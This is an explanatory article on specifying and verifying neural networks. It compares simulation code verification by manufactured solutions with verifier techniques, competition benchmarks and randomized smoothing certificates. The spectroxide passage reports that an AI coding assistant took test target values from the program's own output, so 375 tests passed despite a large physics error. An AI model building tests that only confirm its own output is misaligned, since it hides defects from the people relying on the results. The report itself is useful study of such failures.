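# Local robustness, monotonicity and invariance as partial specifications of neural networks

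## What does code verification give a simulation, and what is missing for a learned model?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the function roughly reproduces a set of examples. Networks now recognise images and speech, help with medical diagnosis and forecast the weather. Errors in some of these uses are dangerous, so a research field has developed to prove mathematical properties of networks. These properties are mostly narrow, such as that no small change to a particular photograph will alter the label the network gives it, or that raising one input while the others stay fixed never lowers the output. Such a proof does not establish whether the network computes the function its makers wanted.

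Scientific computing has a stronger kind of check because the equations are written before the program that solves them. The equations for airflow over a wing, for example, can serve as a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Neural networks usually have nothing comparable, and how much that matters depends on what engineers can do with such equations.

### Verification and validation

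*Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out step by step approximately how a mathematical model behaves. The model is often a set of differential equations, which relate quantities to their rates of change. A computer cannot treat space and time as continuous, so the program divides space into a grid and time into steps, and replaces each rate of change with a difference between neighbouring values. This replacement, called discretisation, always introduces some error.

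A simulation may be wrong because the program solves its equations badly or because the equations are the wrong ones. Verification checks for the first problem and validation checks for the second. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, describes them as "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations". For example, a program might solve the equation for heat flow through a dry wall perfectly and still mispredict the temperature of a real room because the real wall is damp. Someone has to measure the room to find that error, because verification only checks how well the program solves its equations.

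*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) further divides verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification checks the program and its algorithm for mistakes, and is generally done once for each set of program options. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run, so engineers must repeat it whenever the problem changes significantly. Philosophers dispute whether verification and validation can be separated this neatly in practice, but the distinction is clear enough to show what the equations contribute.

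### The order-of-accuracy test

One way to verify a program is to have an expert judge whether its output seems right. A stronger test is to compare the output with a known exact solution and check whether the error is small, or whether it shrinks as the grid gets finer. Roy recommends a more demanding test, which checks whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts. It catches most mistakes, because a mistake in one term can easily change that rate while leaving the output plausible.

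The predicted rate comes from the discretisation. Take the equation for heat spreading along a rod, where T is temperature, x is position, t is time and α measures how easily heat spreads:

∂T/∂t − α ∂²T/∂x² = 0

A simple scheme replaces the time derivative with the change in temperature over one time step divided by Δt, and the second space derivative with (T₊ − 2T + T₋)/Δx², where T is the temperature at a grid point and T₊ and T₋ are the temperatures at its two neighbours. Taylor expansion shows that the leading terms the scheme leaves out are proportional to Δt and Δx², so its formal order of accuracy is first in time and second in space. Halving Δx should therefore cut the spatial part of the error to a quarter.

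To get the observed order, suppose the error E behaves like C·hᵖ, where h is the grid spacing, C is a constant and p is the order. Run the program on a coarse grid and on a grid r times finer. Dividing one error by the other removes C, and taking logarithms gives

p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln(r)

Suppose halving the grid spacing cuts the error from 0.0400 to 0.0101. The ratio is about 3.96, so the observed order is p = log₂(3.96), or about 1.99, compared with a theoretical order of 2. The small gap is normal because the formula neglects higher-order terms, which become negligible only as the grid gets finer. A mistake that reduced the scheme to first order would have left an error near 0.0200 and an observed order near 1. If the program were converging to the wrong answer, the error would stop falling and the observed order would drift towards zero.

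### Manufactured solutions

The test requires an exact solution, and equations worth simulating rarely have a convenient one. The solutions that exist can be too simple to test every part of the program. Roy gives the example of fluid between a fixed plate and a parallel moving one. The velocity varies linearly across the gap, so the diffusion term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A program that multiplied that term by the wrong constant would still get the right answer.

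Refining the grid without an exact solution does not solve the problem either, because it establishes only what *FrFNO* (2026) calls "self-convergence", meaning that the output converges, but possibly to the wrong solution.

The method of manufactured solutions gets round this by choosing the answer first and then constructing a problem that has it. Roy sets out six steps, which look like this for the heat equation:

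1. Write down the governing equation, ∂T/∂t − α ∂²T/∂x² = 0.
2. Choose a smooth function to be the answer, say T = sin(x)·cos(t). It need not describe any real rod.
3. Substitute it into the equation. The left side comes to α·sin(x)·cos(t) − sin(x)·sin(t) instead of zero. Put that expression on the right side as an extra source of heat, and the chosen function solves the modified equation exactly.
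4. Run the program on the modified equation over several grids, taking the starting and boundary values from the chosen function. Since the scheme is only first order in time, cut the time step to a quarter each time the grid spacing halves.
5. Subtract the chosen function from the output to get the error on each grid.
6. Compute the observed order and compare it with the formal order.

The choice in step 2 takes some care, because part of the program goes untested if any derivative vanishes or one term swamps the others. Roy illustrates the method with two programs for frictionless fluid flow, Premo and Wind, on five grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points. Both programs use second-order schemes, and their errors fell at second order.

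The method is still in use. Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *spectroxide*, applied it to a program that computes how releases of energy in the early universe distort the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from that period. An AI assistant wrote all of the roughly 12,000 lines of Rust code. The physicists chose a bell-shaped bump with a slowly oscillating height as their manufactured answer, and the errors fell at the designed orders of convergence. A run of the complete solver reproduced its manufactured answer to within 2.5 parts in 10,000.

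### What a pass supports

If a program passes, that is good evidence that, with the options tested and for smooth solutions, it approximates the solutions of the stated equations, and that finer grids bring it closer at a known rate. Passing does not prove that the program is correct. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a Sandia National Laboratories report from 2000, states that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, and uses blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it misses, such as those that only make the program slow. *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the method to gases and plasmas made of colliding particles, comparing average changes in velocity. This comparison misses subtler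 errors that leave the average unchanged, so the paper also checks the distribution of angles at which particles scatter.

Passing code verification does not show that the equations describe the world, and it may not show that the program contains the equations its makers intended. Baker and colleagues state that the method certifies the discretisation of whatever formula the code contains, and leaves the physics of the formula to other checks. They report five physics errors that people caught after the automated test suite had missed them. One error made a process by which electrons emit light about 10¹¹ times too weak. The program still passed 375 tests because the AI assistant had taken the target values for every relevant test from the program's own output. The physicists found the error by comparing results with published work.

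Manufactured solutions also need equations that exist independently of the program. A source term derived from the equation on paper can expose a wrong formula in the code, but one derived from the code will contain the same mistake and so can't reveal it.

### A function fitted to examples

A simple network is a composition of layers, each applied to the output of the one before. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as the function x ↦ a(Ax + b), where x is a list of numbers, A is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and a is a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is therefore as precise a mathematical object as any simulation.

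It is hard to say what a learned model ought to compute. Bollig gives a tiny two-layer network whose weights are 0, 1 and −1, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. He then changes the weights, and the new network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It may be a slightly inaccurate version of the first network, or it may compute something else quite accurately. We cannot tell which from the weights, because the answer depends on the intended function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the makers want.

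The makers could write that function down for two numbers, but not for photographs of animals, because no one can define "dog" in terms of pixels. Bollig remarks that if we had such a definition, we probably would not need the network. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, write that people use networks "exactly when" logical specifications of correctness are unavailable, and that the data is then the only specification. This is usually true, and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, likewise describe machine learning as traditionally the tool for problems with example inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. But "exactly" is too strong, because some networks imitate a program or approximate the solutions of known equations, and a full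 check may be possible for them. *FrFNO* is about a network of this kind, though its manufactured solutions test the conventional solver that serves as a reference.

Examples are a poor substitute for equations because they give the answer at only finitely many points, and infinitely many functions pass through those points but differ elsewhere. Developers test networks on examples held back from training, but engineers call this validation because it compares the output with the world. Developers can also verify that the software multiplies its matrices correctly. This shows that the computer evaluates the weights faithfully, but it gives limited assurance about the network because nobody chose the weights for a stated reason.

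### Specifications as sets of functions

A statement can apply to every input without giving the correct output, which places it between a full set of equations and a set of examples. We can compare such statements by asking which of all possible functions from inputs to outputs satisfy each one. We write g for the intended function.

A full specification gives the correct output g(x) for every input x and admits only functions f whose output f(x) is always within a stated tolerance τ of g(x). A partial specification is a set of conditions that any correct function, including g, should meet, but that many wrong functions also meet.

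Conservation of energy is an example from simulation. At one stage, Baker and colleagues' program conserved energy but computed the wrong spectrum, because it returned absorbed energy to the radiation by the wrong route. Testing the total energy could not have caught this error.

Partial specifications can be combined, and each new one may shrink the set of functions that satisfy them all. A set of properties is determining if at most one function satisfies all of them. If all the properties are true of g, that function is g. If one of them is false of g, the properties may single out a wrong function, or none.

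Four kinds of property come up most often. Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input x₀. In the form that Cordeiro and colleagues give,

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ, for every x

where the bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier, the condition is usually that the label stays the same. If a photograph shows a cat, a copy with slightly dimmer pixels should still get the label "cat".

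Monotonicity concerns the direction of change. For a chosen input i,

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

or the reverse inequality, when the output should never rise. A taxi meter should not charge less for a longer ride at the same hour and the same rate.

Invariance means that the output ignores a stated transformation. For every transformation R in some collection, such as all rotations or all reorderings,

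f(R(x)) = f(x)

The total on a supermarket receipt does not depend on the order in which the cashier scans the items. Equivariance is the companion property, in which the output changes along with the input:

f(R(x)) = R′(f(x))

where R′ is the corresponding transformation of the output. Convert a list of prices from euros to dollars, and shuffling the list beforehand shuffles the converted prices in the same way.

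A function can have all four properties without being uniquely determined by them. The earlier example, the larger of two numbers, has all four. Swapping the inputs leaves the result unchanged, and raising either input never lowers the result. Moving both inputs by at most ε moves the result by at most ε. Adding the same amount to both inputs adds that amount to the result, which is a form of equivariance. The smaller of the two numbers and their average also have these properties, so even a perfect proof of all four would not distinguish the three functions.

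Two other properties together form a determining set: the output is at least as large as each input, and it equals one of them. Only the larger number meets both. Neither property is enough alone, since the larger number plus one meets the first and the smaller number meets the second.

That example is easy because everyone knew the function beforehand and could pick properties to suit it. Nobody can write down the function for a network that reads X-rays or steers a car, so the properties have to come from somewhere else. The question is whether people can find enough true properties of such a function, and prove that the network has them, for the properties to serve as its specification, as equations do for a simulation.

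## What does a neural network verifier prove, and how?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a region, or to find an input where it fails. Most regions contain too many inputs to test each one. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may go up by one brightness level, go down by one or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images.

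### Queries

A question for a verifier, or query, consists of an input region and an output condition. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The condition is a set of inequalities that the outputs should satisfy. Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Let the region be 0.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.1 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3, and let the condition be f > 0.1.

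The verifier looks for a point in the box where the condition fails, which here means f ≤ 0.1. If it shows that no such point exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, that point is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Otherwise the verifier stops or runs out of time without determining whether the property holds.

For local robustness, the region is a small box around a photograph, and the condition is that the original label keeps a higher score than every other label.

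### Bounding the output

Testing individual points can find a counterexample but cannot rule one out, so verifiers compute bounds on the output instead. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound at each step. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Both are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a lower bound of 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 and an upper bound of 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. The interval [0, 0.8] contains every value of f, but it is too wide to prove that f is above 0.1.

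It is too wide because interval arithmetic forgets that both neurons receive the same x₁. For f to reach 0, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other. Linear bounds avoid this problem by writing each neuron as a formula in the inputs:

f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

Now x₁ cancels. Since x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, f lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which proves the property for every point in the box. In a larger network, the verifier does this layer by layer, a technique called linear bound propagation.

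Both sets of limits are sound, meaning the true output never falls outside them. A verifier that uses sound limits never reports a false property as proved, provided its code has no bugs and handles rounding correctly. Loose limits can only make it fail to prove a true property.

### When the sign of a ReLU is undecided

The example was easy because neither ReLU received a negative number. Suppose we move the box so that x₁ runs from 0.1 to 0.5, while x₂ still runs from 0.1 to 0.3. Now x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.4. The second ReLU is sometimes active and sometimes zero, so no single linear formula describes it.

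Verifiers deal with this by relaxation, which means trapping the bent ReLU function between two straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use constraints of this form. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, the upper line is (2/3)(z + 0.2). Putting x₁ − x₂ in place of z gives

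f ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (2/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)

The right side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.1, where it is about 0.067. This lower bound is much tighter than the −0.2 that interval arithmetic would have given, but it still does not prove that f > 0.1. The point (0.1, 0.1) is now a candidate counterexample, but running the network there gives 0.2, so it is a false alarm.

The upper limit on f is 0.8 when α = 0. When α = 1 it is 0.6, which in this case is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts its relaxations by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes that tighten the limits.

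### Branch and bound

The verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is active and f = 2x₂. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero and f = x₁ + x₂. In both cases f is at least 0.2, and together they cover the whole box, which proves the property.

This method, branch and bound, works as follows:

1. Calculate limits on the output. If they prove the property, this case is finished.
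2. If they do not, take the suspicious input and run the network on it. If it breaks the condition, stop and report a counterexample.
3. If it was a false alarm, choose an undecided ReLU and split the case in two, according to whether its input is positive or negative.
4. Repeat for each new case until none is left.

The number of cases can double with every split. Twenty undecided ReLUs allow about a million combinations, though the verifier usually settles many cases early. The choice of which ReLU to split first therefore matters a lot, and some tools estimate which split would tighten the output limits most. Others divide the input box instead, which works well if the network has only a few inputs.

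A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, once every ReLU in a case has a known sign, the network is linear there and needs no relaxation. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. One example is SuperSimple, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds without splitting, and stops. It came ninth out of 13 tools, so simple methods can settle a fair number of queries.

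In practice, a verifier does not always have enough time to answer a query. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries (about 5%). For one network, it timed out on 14.33%.

### What the verification competition checks

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, is the best record of which properties researchers check. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related queries. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track otherwise. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing.

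*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) gives the results for seven tools. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The table lists its results on some of the main benchmarks. VGG-16 and the vision transformers were in the extended track.

| Property | Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
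|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label after small pixel changes | CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| | TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| | VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| | Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Same label after a tiny camera movement | MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Same label after slanting a digit | Distribution shift | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 65 | 7 | 0 |
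| Same label after rewording a sentence | safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Output within a stated range | Image generator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Limited error, and monotonicity | Computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for aircraft advice | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Robustness, monotonicity and ranges | Remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |

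Robustness of image classifiers is the most common subject, and all 124 regular-track queries that the winner, α,β-CROWN, left open were about image classifiers. The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a query is. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of those queries let only a single pixel vary. It left open 75 of the 200 queries on the vision transformers, which are much smaller. They have two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%, because the proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

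Some benchmarks test robustness to meaningful changes, such as moving a camera or rewording a sentence, instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In MetaRoom, the classifier should still recognise the object in a room when the camera shifts by around a hundred-thousandth of a metre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network classifies. The verifier checks that the network gives the same label to every point in the smallest box around the lists for a set of generated rewordings. It does not examine the language model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

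Other benchmarks limit the output itself. In one, a network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network should estimate roughly that distance from the picture. The computer-systems benchmark includes networks that predict where a record sits in a database, and the verifier checks whether the prediction error stays within bounds. It also includes networks that estimate how many records a search will return, where a larger input should give a larger estimate. Further benchmarks contain safety conditions for controllers and power grids.

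A few benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One turns 100 random logic puzzles into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the benchmark's proposer knows which ones, so a wrong answer from a verifier exposes a bug in it.

The totals measure how good the tools are. They do not estimate how often networks are safe, because a different selection of queries would have given quite different totals for the same networks. safeNLP alone supplied 1,080 of the 2,575 solved queries and 647 of the 1,082 counterexamples. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excluded images that a basic method could already verify, and kept a small share with known counterexamples to catch faulty tools.

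The 2026 competition was larger, with 3,373 queries in the regular track and 245 in the extended track. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN in first place again in the results the organisers presented that July. Vibecheck, a newcomer built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, and the French tool PyRAT came third. Most of the leading tools now run some version of branch and bound on graphics processors.

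### A collection of properties for one network

Most benchmarks concentrate on one kind of property. The remaining-life estimator from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, has three, so it is a small example of a specification built from several pieces. Its networks use a series of sensor readings from a mechanical component to predict how much longer the component will last. A good prediction lets an airline replace parts when needed instead of on a fixed schedule.

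Kaulen and colleagues reproduce Collins's description of the properties:

- Robustness: the prediction stays stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by between 5% and 40%.
- Monotonicity: the prediction moves in the right direction when inputs shift by between 5% and 20% from a given point.
- If-then ranges: if certain inputs lie within stated ranges, the prediction lies within an expected range.

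The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, since each starts from a point picked at random from the test data. Local monotonicity is much easier to check than full monotonicity because the starting point x₀ is fixed, so f(x₀) is a known number and the verifier only has to compare other outputs with it. It is also a weaker property. If the prediction should never fall as an input rises, a network whose prediction rose from 100 hours at x₀ to 140 and then fell to 120 would still pass, because the prediction never drops below 100.

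Of the 62 queries, the tools proved 39 and refuted 23. Six of the seven tools settled all 62. For a network of this size, choosing properties that specify enough of what the network should do is harder than checking them.

Collins, which wrote a 2023 report on formal methods with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. Robustness queries, monotonicity queries and if-then rules contribute very unequally to that aim. An estimator that always predicted 500 hours would pass every robustness query, and every monotonicity query that allows the output to stay level. Only an if-then rule whose range excludes 500 would expose the error. The if-then rules therefore contain most of the specification's information about real components, and someone who knows those components has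 to write them.

When a query is refuted, the counterexample proves that the network violates the property, but either the network or the property could be wrong. If 16 readings change by 40%, the component may be wearing out, and a good estimator should then change its prediction.

### Properties that compare two runs

Local properties compare the network's output with a fixed number. Many useful properties instead compare two outputs, both of which can vary. One is global robustness, which Fukuda and colleagues define for a whole box of inputs Ω:

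for all x and x′ in Ω, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any single input. Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the car in front. Two nearly identical traffic situations should never lead to drastically different braking, wherever in the box they occur. Full monotonicity has the same structure, since both of the inputs it compares can vary. So does one form of fairness that Bollig mentions, under which a network ignores sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. Two applicants who differ only in such a feature should get the same result.

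To check such a property, a verifier can place two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights but separate inputs. It then subtracts one output from the other and bounds the difference. Global robustness requires the difference to stay between −δ and δ, and monotonicity requires that f(x′) − f(x) is never negative.

Calculating the limits for each copy separately can overestimate how much their outputs differ. In the small network from before, with its original box, each output lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so separate limits allow a difference of up to 0.4. But f = 2x₂ throughout this box, so the real difference is 2(x₂ − x₂′), which is at most 0.1 when the two inputs differ by at most 0.05 in each coordinate. To find this smaller limit, a verifier has to track how the two runs are related.

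Fukuda and colleagues compare two runs of a network by adding a new quantity for each neuron, the difference between its values in the two runs. In a linear step the biases cancel, so the weights apply directly to the differences. If the two inputs to a ReLU differ by d, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. When the sign of d is unknown, the verifier needs a relaxation here as well.

The tool SABRE applies branch and bound to the differences between two runs of a network. It splits a case according to which run has the larger value at a neuron, whereas an ordinary verifier splits according to whether the neuron is active. In a tiny example from the paper, an ordinary split bounds the difference between two outputs between −0.15 and 0.15, and a split on the difference narrows this to −0.067 to 0.15. On 817 problems, which included collision-avoidance networks and image classifiers,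 SABRE solved more than the methods it was compared with and took less time.

SABRE is still incomplete. Even if we know that d is positive, the two outputs can differ by anything from 0 to d, depending on whether the neuron is active in each run. Splitting only on differences never removes that uncertainty, so some true properties may remain unproved.

### Why the standard query language made this difficult

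For years the competition's language for queries had no direct way to express a comparison between two runs. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write out what a query in this language, VNN-LIB, amounts to. Slightly simplified, it is

for every x, if a ≤ x ≤ b and y = f(x), then c ≤ y ≤ d and yₚ ≤ yₖ

where a, b, c and d are lists of fixed limits, and the last part requires one output to be no larger than certain others. The formula contains one input and one run of one network. It has no place for a second run f(x′), or for a condition such as x ≤ x′ that links two inputs.

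Alberti and colleagues trace this to the field's focus on local robustness, which VNN-LIB was designed for. Researchers favour local robustness because they can state it without defining the correct output for every image or text.

Users can get around the restriction by moving the missing part of the property into the network. For monotonicity, we can build a larger network that takes an input x and a step s, calculates x′ = x + s, and returns f(x′) − f(x). The step can range from zero to some maximum for the chosen input feature and must be zero for the others. The query then has the standard form, with a box of inputs and the condition that the output is at least zero. Some pairs will have x′ slightly outside the original box. A proof still covers every pair inside the box, but a counterexample with x′ outside it would not count.

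CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, performs this kind of editing automatically. The user writes the property in a richer language, and CAISAR builds the network and passes it to one of nine verification tools. The main drawback of the two-copy approach is that the verifier has to analyze twice as many neurons and may not take advantage of the two halves being identical.

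Even properties of a single run have a related problem. Developers often rescale inputs before a network receives them, and VNN-LIB files did not record this step. Suppose an engineer wants a guarantee for temperatures between 20 and 25 degrees, but the network receives temperatures rescaled to between 0 and 1. Someone has to convert the limits to the new scale, and if they make a mistake, the verifier's proof may be correct but will cover the wrong temperature range.

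Version 2.0 of the language, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, removes many of these restrictions. According to Ladner and colleagues, it can express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. The PyRAT team extended their tool to handle these relations directly. Most other tools could read most of the new files, but fell back on the old version when a file contained something they didn't support.

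Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition were available only in the new language. Two of them, one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, are for collision avoidance, and a third is for adaptive cruise control. Each has 50 of the competition's 3,618 queries. Fewer than half of the participants voted for them, so they went into the extended track.

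## How does a proof of robustness differ from a statistical certificate?

Proofs of robustness can take a long time on large networks, so engineers also use statistical methods, which run the network on random inputs and work out what the results imply. This gives three kinds of claim:

- Proof: the label stays the same for every input in the region.
- Sampling: if someone draws an input at random from the region, the label changes with at most a stated probability.
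- Randomized smoothing: a modified version of the network keeps its label for every input within a stated distance.

Sampling and smoothing rely on a finite number of random draws, which may be unrepresentative, so their claims come with a stated chance of being false.

### Sampling a region

Suppose we draw n inputs independently from a region and the network labels all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

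q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. After 10,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

This calculation works for a network of any size, but it only covers inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Suppose a classifier of 32 by 32 colour images fails only when all 3,072 colour values are in the upper half of their allowed ranges. A uniformly random input meets that condition about once in 10⁹²⁵ draws, so sampling will almost certainly miss the problem, but an attacker can produce such an input by brightening every pixel. The 3/n bound is useful against random sensor noise if the engineer knows the noise distribution, but not against inputs that an attacker chooses.

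Conformal prediction is a related method that bounds the size of an output. We run the network on n random inputs and record how far the output moves for each. The result for a new input drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 results, so it exceeds the largest recorded value with probability at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% with 999 samples. The verification tool NNV includes a conformal method. In their entry for Kaulen and colleagues, its developers say the method is better suited to large networks but can give only probabilistic guarantees.

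### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing uses random samples to get a guarantee that does hold against an attacker. It does this by replacing the original network f with a smoothed classifier g. In the definition by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, g adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

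g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Suppose f labels noisy copies of a photograph x "cat" with probability p, which is more than half. An attacker then changes the photograph by δ. The noisy copies of the new photograph form the same cloud of points as before, moved by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so "cat" cannot lose much of its majority. To find the guaranteed distance, we calculate the most it could lose:

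1. We know only that the points f labels "cat" have probability p under the original cloud. Among all sets of points with that probability, we want the one that loses the most when the cloud moves by δ. Cohen and colleagues show, with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, that the worst set is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
2. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ. For the worst set to have probability p, its boundary must lie at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
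3. Moving the cloud by δ brings its centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The probability of "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. The smoothed classifier still answers "cat" if this probability is above one half, which requires ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. With more than two classes, the full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The runner-up's probability p₂ can be at most 1 − p, and *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) uses that limit to get back the simpler formula.

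In the two-class case, nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for any δ longer than the certified radius, some network has the same p at x but makes g change its label at x + δ.

### A worked certificate

We cannot calculate p exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure. We use a first batch of noisy copies to find the most common class, then a separate batch to compute a lower limit on its probability by the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps the chance of setting the limit too high below a chosen value.

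Suppose all 100,000 copies in the second batch come out as "cat", and we permit an error probability of 0.001. If the true probability of "cat" is p, the chance that every copy agrees is p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The lower limit is the value of p that makes this chance 0.001:

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius R is about 3.8σ, or about 1.9 if σ is 0.5. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation within a radius of 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

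No set of 100,000 samples can certify a radius of more than 3.8σ at this error level, however robust g is. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ, and doubling the original limit to 7.6σ would take more than 500 trillion. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of unaltered images with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

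The error probability of 0.001 is the chance that unlucky samples made the limit on p too high, not the fraction of changes that will fool the classifier. If the limit is correct, no change shorter than R alters g's label, even if an attacker chooses it. But certifying 10,000 photographs this way could produce up to 10 false certificates on average.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may still change its label after a tiny change to x, so the user has to deploy g. Each prediction then requires running f on many noisy copies of the input, and it also has a small chance of error.

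### When verifiers are wrong

A proof involves no sampling, but it is only as reliable as the program that produced it. VNN-COMP gives some evidence of how often these programs are wrong. When one program reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see which program is right.

In 2025 this check gave inconsistent results, with some counterexamples violating the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently and the outputs were very close to the limit. Kaulen and colleagues therefore give two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepts a counterexample if it comes within 0.000001 of violating the property. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the regular track, including violations reported without a valid counterexample.

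| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox has by far the most errors because it is a sampling tool. It tests points spread evenly through the region, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

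The other increases are harder to interpret because a tolerance changes which inputs count as counterexamples. Suppose a property requires an output above 0.1, and the lowest output in the region is 0.1000005. The property is true, but with the tolerance, the input that gives this output counts as a counterexample, so a tool that correctly proved the property gets a penalty.

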